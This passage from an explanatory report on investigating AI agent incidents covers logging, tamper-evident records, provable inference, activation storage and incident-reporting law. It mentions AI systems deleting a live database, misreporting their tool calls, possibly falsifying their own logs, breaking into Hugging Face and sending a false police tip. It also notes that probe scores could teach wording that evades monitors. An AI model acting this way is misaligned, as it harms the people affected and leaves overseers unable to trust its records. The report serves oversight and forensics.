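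A link marked "used" means only that the information was available. The second model call used its entire input, so the graph connects the deletion command as strongly to the engineer's greeting as to the name "cust-old". The graph narrows the list of possible triggers but doesn't show which one led to the command.

Ordinary execution traces are suited to tasks such as finding a slow service, but they record too little for an investigation. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI that set common names for model calls, agent runs and tool executions, so that one product can read another's traces. A trace is a tree of timed operations called spans, each pointing to the operation that started it. In the ticket company's trace, the listing and the deletion would both branch from the agent's run, with their durations, but nothing would connect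 the name in the list to the name in the command. The conventions also make the text of prompts and answers optional, so a trace can follow the standard and still omit what the model received.

### The agent's own account of its reasons

Neither a provenance graph nor a trace has a standard field for why the agent took a step. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes one in its Agent Execution Record. At every step, the agent fills in its intent, what it observed and what it inferred. In the paper's running example, an agent investigates a database that users can't reach. It checks three servers to find the one that is failing, observes that the third is refusing connections, and infers that this is the immediate cause but not the root cause. It then revises its plan, and the record keeps both versions and the step that prompted the change.

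Vispute and Kadam's best argument for these fields is that two runs can contain identical tool calls made for different reasons. An agent might check the servers because they come next on its list or because it recognised an error code. The reasoning text might show which, but its wording varies from run to run, so a thousand runs are hard to compare. Fixed fields let investigators count, for example, how often an agent changes its plan after the first step.

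The weakness is that the agent writes the entries itself. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may make up a tidy story afterwards or produce plausible entries with little content. They defend the practice by noting that doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reported, yet still form the basis of audits. The comparison is limited because a hospital can question a doctor about a note and discipline one who falsifies it. An agent fills in the intent field because the form has one, much as the PocketOS agent wrote its confession because it was asked to.

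The agent's account is direct evidence of what it wrote, but only testimony about why it acted. If the agent wrote "this is the live customer database" at 02:13, before deleting it, then its output contained the correct identification, and it would be hard to claim afterwards that nothing in the run pointed to live data. If it wrote "deleting because this is a leftover copy", an investigator needs independent support for that reason.

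Some of an agent's reports are easy to check against its actions. If an agent reports ruling out a network fault, it should have run a network test. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region while its tool call specified Ashburn. The tool call shows that the report was false, but not why the agent made it.

Asking for these fields can also affect the agent. Vispute and Kadam write that the request often improves the quality of its answers. That may be welcome, but the company is then observing an agent that behaves somewhat differently from the one it had before. A recorder that only copies the traffic avoids this change.

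### What a real agent left on disk

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks and copied the disk after each one. Comparing successive copies showed which files each task had changed.

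OpenClaw's session files held the user's messages, the agent's replies, and every tool call with its arguments, result and time. Backup files preserved older configurations, and other files listed scheduled tasks and work handed to subagents. Deleting a conversation renamed its file but left the contents in place.

The complete model input was missing because OpenClaw assembles it just before each call, from the system prompt, memory files, tool descriptions and conversation, and doesn't save it. Investigators can approximate it from the surviving files, but those may have changed since, and the transcript doesn't capture edits the user made directly. The reasoning was often incomplete too, because providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the full text, and OpenClaw can store only what it receives. Gruber and Hilgert still found the summaries from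 Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful.

OpenClaw's runtime logs sometimes listed the tools available to the model. They could also expose tampering, since a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody edited the transcript. But each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files older than 24 hours. If the ticket company had been running OpenClaw, an engineer who restarted it a week later to investigate would have destroyed the logs from the night of the deletion.

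Even a good map of the files has limits. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file it reads periodically, so an investigator has to check both. Gruber and Hilgert also examined only the disk, and some of what was missing there might have been in the machine's memory or network traffic.

### What a purpose-built recorder captures

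NovaFabric is an open-source recorder designed for this job. It intercepts calls to models and tools as they leave the agent's program, instead of relying on the agent framework's own logs (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). It saves each run as a folder of plain files covering model calls, tool calls, the software environment, and the links between inputs and outputs. By default it stores the full request and response of each model call, which fills the largest gap in OpenClaw's files.

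Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that NovaFabric can miss information. If the recorder fails, the agent keeps running, because the system is designed to put the customer's work first. A separate health file notes the lost events, so an investigator knows there is a gap. Unless the operator selects a more detailed setting, NovaFabric stores many tool payloads only as hashes, or digital fingerprints. An investigator who already has a copy of a document can use the hash to confirm that the agent received it, but nobody can recover a lost document from its hash.

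The recorder's "minimal" setting currently stores full prompts and responses, although it is meant to store only metadata. A scanner removes secrets that match known patterns but misses passwords and several types of key. A company that installs NovaFabric to gather evidence therefore has to protect a sensitive archive.

### Making later changes detectable

The people who hold a record often have a reason to alter it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect the change, though it doesn't prevent it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, written H below, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

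A hash chain includes the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes the volume's name in entry 5, h₅ and every later hash change. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute all of these in about a second, so the chain protects the log only if somebody else already holds a later hash to compare with. A chain is also inefficient when a court or regulator needs to check a single entry. With 1.2 million entries, proving that an early one belongs can take almost 1.2 million hashes, or 38 megabytes.

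A Merkle tree makes this proof much smaller. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs those, until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries a, b, c and d, the root is

H(H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)))

To prove that c is in the log, the company supplies c, H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. The checker hashes c, joins the result with H(d) and hashes the pair. The checker then joins that hash with the combined hash of a and b, hashes again and compares the result with the root. The proof needs one supplied hash per level, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries, so a log of 1.2 million needs a twenty-first level and a proof of at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each.

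Older NovaFabric logs filled an odd-sized level by repeating its last hash, so a log of a, b, c had the same root as a log of a, b, c, c. Someone could have added a duplicate entry without changing the root. The root now also commits to the number of entries.

A short proof is enough to check one entry. To check every hash in the log, NovaFabric recomputes the root from all of them, which takes about 1.4 seconds per million entries, not counting database delays. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier target of 200 milliseconds because no release had met it.

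All of these checks depend on having the right root. A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed the root, but if the ticket company holds the key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. An outside timestamp helps if it comes from an authority that the checker trusts. Anyone can set up a timestamp service and sign whatever time they like, so NovaFabric labels a timestamp "unanchored" when the checker hasn't supplied a trusted authority.

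It is better still to have an outside witness, such as an auditor or insurer, countersign each new root. The company sends the root with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the company gave the insurer one version of the log and the regulator another, the two could discover this by comparing roots. A company that sends roots on the hour could still rewrite the record of the 02:14 deletion until 03:00. NovaFabric supports witnesses as an experimental feature. Without a witness, a proof stored alongside the record shows only that the record is consistent with itself.

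### Capturing the truth in the first place

A tamper-evident log can prove that an entry hasn't changed since capture, but not that it was true when captured. For example, NovaFabric versions before 0.105 could count one model call twice, once as the program's request and once as the network traffic carrying it. Any such error remains in the sealed total of an old record, so an investigator has to recount the calls from the underlying entries.

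An agent that can write to its own log poses a greater risk, because it can add false entries or leave things out, and the hashes will still match. NovaFabric normally keeps its record in a folder that the agent's program can write to. After the run, it treats that folder as untrusted and removes certain planted files, such as links pointing elsewhere on the machine. This clean-up is sensible, but the agent could already have tampered with the record by then.

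Vispute and Kadam record an agent's actions in logs that the agent can read but not modify. They put a wrapper around each tool server to log every request and response, log each shell command before it runs, and watch the file system for changes. After the run, a separate program compares these logs with the agent's own record and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which falls when the agent has invented a call, hidden one or misreported its details. The shell log records that a Python script started but not everything the script then did, though the file watcher captures some of what is missing.

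For the most serious actions, the best record usually comes from the system that carried them out. The ticket company's storage provider can log the deletion on its own machines, under its own account, where neither the agent nor the engineer can edit it. If that log matches the company's, an investigator has two records that would be hard to falsify together.

### Proving which model answered

A company that uses another company's model over the internet can record everything it sends and receives without knowing which model produced the answers. Each response includes a model name, but the company has to trust that the name is correct. The provider or an intermediary could substitute a smaller model to save money, and the company might not be able to tell from the text alone. An investigator who later tested the advertised model would then be testing the wrong one.

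Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic way for a provider to prove which model produced a response. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each response a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof is a zkSNARK, so it is short and quick to check, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

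Simpler options still require trusting someone. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion, and that secure hardware shifts the trust to the chip's manufacturer. Rerunning the model avoids both problems but requires the weights and the full input, which customers of closed models don't have.

Computational overhead was long the main obstacle. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. By November, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported an overhead of 70–95 times for Anthropic's system. According to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, FlashProve handled a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 400.7 billion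 parameters. Song notes that the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model processes its input, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even with an overhead of 70 times, nobody would prove ten million actions a day, but an investigator might need a proof of only one call, the one that produced the deletion command.

FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, but providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. The two versions can give different answers on long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely. When that happens, even an honest provider has no valid proof for the answer it gave.

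Song's design instead checks random samples of the real floating-point computation. By default, it guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation in a category is wrong. Each check then has at most a one-in-two chance of missing the problem, so the chance that 105 checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, a provider's chance of succeeding would be about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion. Catching a provider that cheats on only a tenth of the computation would take 691 checks per category. Song has produced proofs for models much smaller than Maverick. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, using a lighter setting with 153 checks in total.

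For the ticket company, such a proof could rule out a substituted model or a secretly altered system prompt. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what the proof covers, so it would still be valid if the storage service had wrongly listed "cust-old" as unused.

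## Storing activations or recomputing them

The ticket company's record now covers what its agent read and wrote, but not the activations in between. A live probe reads these and discards them. Months later, an investigator may want the activations from any layer at any token, perhaps to use a tool that did not exist on the night of the deletion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering activations from a GPU's memory after an incident "largely aspirational" unless someone prepared for it beforehand. The company must either save activations as the network computes them or save enough information to recompute them.

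### What each option costs

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B makes a convenient example because its design is public. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a network of 80 layers with a width of 8,192, which is how many numbers each layer passes to the next for each token. At 2 bytes per number, saving the output of every layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token

or about 1.3 MB. For a long agent run of 10 million tokens, that comes to 13 TB. The tokens themselves take up 40 MB, at 4 bytes each. A single layer takes 164 GB.

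The 13 TB figure leaves out the intermediate values inside each layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts roughly 20 sets of these values per layer. Storing them all would raise the total to about 260 TB.

A company could afford to store 13 TB for one run, but it doesn't know in advance which run will go wrong, so it would have to store them all. A thousand such runs a day would produce 13 petabytes daily. Meta's storage system for training Llama 3, which could hold 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers, would be full in 18 days at that rate.

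Recomputing means feeding the saved tokens through the same model again. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* puts the parameter count at 70.4 billion, so the whole run needs

2 × 70.4 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

Meta got between 3.8 and 4.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each GPU while training its largest Llama 3 model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the recomputation takes about one GPU-hour. Several GPUs would share the work, because the weights take up 141 GB and each of Meta's GPUs had 80 GB of memory.

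The rerun should also be faster than the original, because the investigator already has all the tokens and can process many in parallel, whereas the agent had to produce them one at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), a paper on checking that a provider ran the right model, reports that this often raises throughput three to five times.

Long contexts take more compute, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. For Llama 3.1 70B, this attention step adds about 4 × 8,192 × 80 = 2.6 million operations per earlier token. With 54,000 earlier tokens, attention takes as much compute as everything else combined. If the run repeatedly filled a context of 128,000 tokens, recomputing it would take a little over two GPU-hours. A model of the same shape with contexts of a million tokens would need about ten GPU-hours.

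Investigators usually need to process only part of the agent's run. To examine the moment when the ticket company's agent wrote its deletion command, they need only the context that led up to it. At 128,000 tokens, processing that context takes less than two minutes of GPU time, and they can stop at layer 40 if they want that layer's activations.

### What recomputation depends on

Recomputing activations is easy only if the investigator can feed the model exactly what it received before. The company should save the token numbers, not just the text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. For example, the agent might have written "cust-old" as three tokens, while software that converts the saved text back into tokens might produce two. The activations would then differ from that point on.

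Recomputing activations also requires knowing where each context began and ended, because a token's activations depend on every earlier token in the same context. If the scaffold replaced the first hours of the run with a summary at 01:50, the model processed the name "cust-old" after the summary, not after the original conversation. An investigator who joined the whole log together and ran it through the model would get activations that never occurred during the run.

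The rerun must also use the same weights as the original run, including any adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises a model for one task or customer). Without the adapter, the rerun would still produce plausible activations, but from a different model than the agent used.

Computers round numbers differently on different set-ups. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results down to the last bit on NVIDIA GPUs with ordinary software, except for some models with compressed weights. This required the same type of GPU, software versions, weight format, division of work between GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests a GPU processes together). Most of these settings stay fixed for months, and recording the batch size adds one whole number per step.

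An investigator may not need such precision. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, a major software update changed the activations by 1–5%. A change of that size probably wouldn't affect how an investigator reads a clear probe score, but it might change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

### Whether the model still exists

The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up less space than one layer's activations from the 10-million-token run, and they can be used to recompute any run of that model. Meta has published them, so anyone can keep a copy. With a closed model, investigators depend on the developer for the weights.

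In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of every model released publicly or "deployed for significant internal use" for at least the lifetime of the company. The weights are the main thing needed to recompute activations, though Anthropic's reasons for keeping them had little to do with forensics. They included users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, the possible welfare of the models, and the risk that a model would misbehave to avoid being replaced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, described the promise as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

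A developer can keep a model after it stops offering it. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to how many it serves. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave 90 days' notice before o3 left ChatGPT in August 2026, and some investigations take longer than that. After a model leaves service, an outside investigator may have to ask the developer to run it.

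The investigator also has to know which version of the model to ask for. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may silently update a model between the incident and the inquiry. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. A proof of inference could supply the part of this link that identifies the model.

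Promises to preserve weights are likely to leave out some research prototypes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release. A promise like Anthropic's would cover such a model only if its internal use counted as significant. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Deleting it would have destroyed evidence and made it impossible to recompute the model's activations.

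### Saving a little at the time

A company can save a small part of the activations without knowing in advance which run will matter, for example by having the live monitor trigger the save. Meta's engineers did something similar with data on communication between GPUs when they trained Llama 3. Their "flight recorder" kept recent details in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries overwrite the oldest. When a watchdog timer expired, the system automatically saved the contents.

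The ticket company could use such a buffer to hold activations from four layers for the last 10,000 tokens, which would take 655 MB per run, and save its contents whenever the monitor raised an alarm. In the earlier example of 10 million actions a day, saving a capture for each of the first monitor's roughly 10,000 alarms would take 6.6 TB a day. Keeping only the 108 captures that pass the second check would reduce this to 71 GB.

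An action the monitor misses leaves no stored activations, although it may be the one that most needs explaining. The buffer may also start too late. If the agent read the list of volumes 15,000 tokens before the deletion, the activations from that moment would already be gone.

Probe scores are small enough to keep for every token, since one probe's scores take up no more space than the tokens themselves. They are most useful when investigators have to search many runs. If the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched after its cybersecurity incidents had averaged 10,000 tokens each and come from Llama 3.1 70B, recomputing their activations would take about 470,000 GPU-hours, while one probe's saved scores would fit in 19 TB. But a score is a single number that measures only what the probe's developer chose to look for, and investigators can't recover the layer's 8,192 numbers from it.

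A provider can also save the model's logits, the scores it gives to the possible next tokens before choosing one. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit providers, estimates that logging the logits behind each discrete choice takes about 1 KB per token, or 10 GB for the run. The logits could show the ticket company whether the agent came close to writing a different volume's name.

### Fingerprints that check a recomputation

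An investigator who recomputes the activations still needs evidence that they match the ones from 02:13. A cryptographic hash saved at the time would confirm this, but only if the recomputed activations were identical to the last bit. In 2025, two groups of researchers published compact fingerprints that tolerate small differences.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) takes the last layer's activations once every 32 tokens and picks out the 128 largest in magnitude. Rounding mostly disturbs small values, so the large ones tend to survive a rerun on other hardware. The method treats each activation's position and value as a point, fits a polynomial through the 128 points using whole-number arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit, and saves the coefficients at 2 bytes each. Saving the positions and values directly would take 6 bytes per activation. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes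 per 32 tokens, or about 81 MB for the 10-million-token run.

To check a run, the verifier recomputes the last layer, finds the 128 largest values in its result and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the mantissas differ too much. Honest reruns with different GPUs and attention software disagreed on at most 28 exponents. A prompt with an added short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 disagreements, and a different model produced at least 125.

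Ong and colleagues therefore report no false positives and no false negatives. They chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same error statistics, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be on fresh data. They also expect minor changes to a prompt and slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. A match is good evidence that the model was not substituted, but weaker evidence that every word of the prompt is right.

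The activation fingerprint that Karvonen and colleagues propose, Activation-DiFR, is simpler. If a is the list of activations for one token, the provider computes

f = Pa

where P is a random matrix that reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, such as eight. The verifier generates the same P from a shared seed, recomputes the activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations usually shows up in the fingerprints.

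One test compared how many bytes per token each method needed to detect a subtle change, in which the provider stored the model's working memory of the context at 8-bit precision to save space. Each method had to separate altered runs from honest ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.999, where 1 is perfect, at a false positive rate below 1%).

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
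| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of GPU | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of GPU | 0.28 bytes per token | 0.56 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of GPU | 7.25 bytes per token | 32 bytes per token |

The averages can fall below one byte because the provider need not fingerprint every token. At these rates, Activation-DiFR would need 3 to 73 MB for the 10-million-token run. Honest reruns vary more when the GPUs differ, so detecting a small change then takes more storage. This is another reason to record the hardware.

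Neither fingerprint proves that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could invent any text, run the model over it and obtain a perfect fingerprint. If someone at the ticket company edited the transcript a week later and generated new fingerprints, those would match the edited version. Each fingerprint should therefore go into a tamper-evident log during the run, preferably with an outside witness.

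Later work has moved towards exact checks. Cankaya proposes hashing a single set of activations deep in the network, such as the last layer's output at the last token of a long sequence. Because these activations depend on nearly everything the model computed before them, a 32-byte hash can stand for the whole context. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't need the original hardware. But comparing hashes shows only whether they match, not how close the activations were, and an honest run could fail if somebody forgot to log the batch size.

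*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a method that lets a verifier check activations without having the weights. The provider divides the computation into chunks, commits to the activations at every boundary, and then proves a few chunks that the verifier selects. For Llama 2 70B, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 21 minutes and checking the proof took 46 seconds. A single false chunk would have had only a 1.9% chance of selection, but the verifier can later request proofs of more chunks, up to all of them. That would suit an investigation, in which one model call suddenly becomes important.

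The provider must not be able to predict the selection, or it can keep generating false activations until the sample misses them. Like FlashProve's proofs, this proof covers a whole-number version of the model. In Lim and Yong's tests, that version agreed with the ordinary one on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time, so an investigator could verify the proof and still have activations that differ from those of the model that acted.

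### When stored activations are worth the cost

For most incidents, the company should save the tokens, the settings and a fingerprint, and recompute the rest. Storing activations makes sense when the exact model is unlikely to be available later.

The clearest case is a model in training, like the one that contacted an outside chatbot from inside OpenAI in September 2026. Training keeps changing the weights, so the version that acted may exist only briefly. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, saving the weights takes 141 GB. Saving every layer's output takes less space if the episode is shorter than about 107,000 tokens, and saving one layer's output takes less up to 8.6 million tokens. The weights are still the better choice if investigators will want to test how the model responds to different input, because stored activations only record what happened the first time.

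Storing activations is also worthwhile when a developer plans to delete a prototype, or when a provider won't run a retired model for outsiders. The ticket company could then ask the provider to save activations from selected layers for a serious incident while the model is still running, though it would have to choose the layers before knowing what it would find.

Stored activations need at least as much protection as the transcript, because they can reveal it. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another proposal for checking inference, treats exposing a model's internal states as a violation of users' privacy. Someone with both the activations and the weights can try to recover the text one token at a time. For each position, they run each of Llama's 128,256 tokens through the model and keep the one whose activations come closest to the saved ones. At the speed assumed above, this takes at most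 about 45 seconds of GPU time per token for a short text, and much less if the company saved an early layer. Recovery is harder if the saved activations start partway through a context, because the attacker has to guess what came before.

Blacking out a customer's name in the transcript achieves little if the original activations remain on another server. A request to delete personal data should cover the activations too. Fingerprints hold much less information, but they can still confirm a guess. If an attacker suspects that a message contained one of twenty names, they can run all twenty versions through the model and see which one matches the fingerprint.

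A competitor could also use activations from a closed model to train an imitation, and an attacker could use saved probe scores to learn which wording avoids setting off an alarm. The ticket company should encrypt both, keep the keys away from the team that runs the agent, and delete routine captures after a fixed period unless an investigator has asked to keep them.

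## What the law requires to be kept and reported

The law partly determines how long a company must keep its records and whom it must tell about an incident. The newest AI laws would mostly not apply to the ticket company, because they target systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and the developers of the most capable models. But its customers could sue over their lost bookings, and the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit applies to any company.

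### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act separates providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one. Its logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I), and others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. An agent that frees up disk space falls into neither group. If the ticket company used an agent to shortlist job applicants, that agent would probably count as high-risk.

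*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale and supervise its operation. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent must decide for itself which events matter. It could argue that a log of tool calls is enough, even without the complete model input that an investigator would want.

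Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may be longer, but data protection law can shorten it. Six months is a short time for a rejected applicant who first has to find out that an agent was involved.

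*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even good system logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture. The ticket company's logs would show the engineer's request, but not whether anyone had the job of watching the agent after the engineer went home. That information would help an investigator, but it is less clear whether Article 12 requires it, because the article covers only events "relevant for" its three purposes.

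Technical standards should eventually settle such questions. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. In the EU, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, but only once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cites the late arrival of standards as a main reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

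### What applies now

Articles 12, 19 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026. The amendments delayed them until December 2, 2027 for those systems and until August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

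The starting date for Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is less clear. The amendments don't list it among the postponed provisions, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates instead. The bank's reading seems closer to what will happen. The rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until the later dates, and the exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole Act, not just the logging duties, so it is hard to find a provider that would have to report under Article 73 today. The Commission's final guidance on the article could clarify the date, but it was still unpublished in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

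Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", already have reporting duties. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information about a model and access to it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

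### Deadlines and the contents of a report

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 73*, sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first, so it can meet the deadline without knowing the cause.

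The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". It can make such changes after giving notice, and it can work on copies before then. If a hiring agent had rejected every applicant over 50, for example, its provider could rerun a copy with different instructions straight away, but should give notice before trying those instructions on the only working version. The rule covers alterations made while investigating, but it's unclear whether it covers an emergency repair. A careful provider would save the old version and send notice in both cases.

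Under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer has to take over reporting if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The deployer therefore needs a working contact at the provider before anything goes wrong.

Developers of models with systemic risk can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. It keeps the 2-, 10- and 15-day reporting limits for similar harms and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's role, and the response. The root cause analysis can come later and must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them,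 including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It keeps the documentation for at least five years, ten times the minimum for logs of high-risk systems.

American state laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent threat, they have 24 hours to alert law enforcement, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its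 developer to evade controls. This narrow definition would exclude the deletion of one company's database.

The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item would cover an internal prototype like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders will rarely see these reports, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that state lawmakers and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services will give the public a summary starting in 2027.

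New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for the Act's reports, which go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legal summaries differ on what starts the 72 hours, so a developer would be wise to count from its first good reason to suspect an incident.

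Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask for the transcript of an ordinary run and find out, before anything has gone wrong, that the company doesn't save the system prompt. A regulator with a one-paragraph incident report would probably learn this only after requesting the prompt.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
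|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days | Disputed, but probably the same dates in practice |
| AI Act rules on systemic risk, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | Report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days and keep records for five years | Act's duty in force; details in the Code are voluntary |
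| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Report within 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an annual independent audit | Audits start in 2028 |

### A log that nobody reads

A reporting deadline of 72 hours or 15 days is useful only if somebody notices the incident. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models includes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic found it about two months later. The transcript presumably existed all that time, and anyone who read it would have seen the problem, but storing a transcript doesn't alert anyone to a problem in it.

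The police had marked the tip as spam, and it would not have been a critical safety incident under any of the state laws. But a serious incident could go unnoticed for just as long. If the 72 hours ran from the event, a report two months later would miss the deadline. In California and under Article 73, the time runs from discovery or awareness, so a company that never looked could report two months after the event and still meet the deadline. By then, other evidence may be gone, because the website's operator may have deleted its access logs and the provider may have updated the model.

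The Commission wants providers to document relevant information continuously, before any serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. For a company whose agents act on other people's systems, that should include scheduled reviews of the agents' transcripts. An automated daily check for messages sent to outsiders would have had a fair chance of finding the Philadelphia tip within a day.

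### Reasoning text, activations and access to the model

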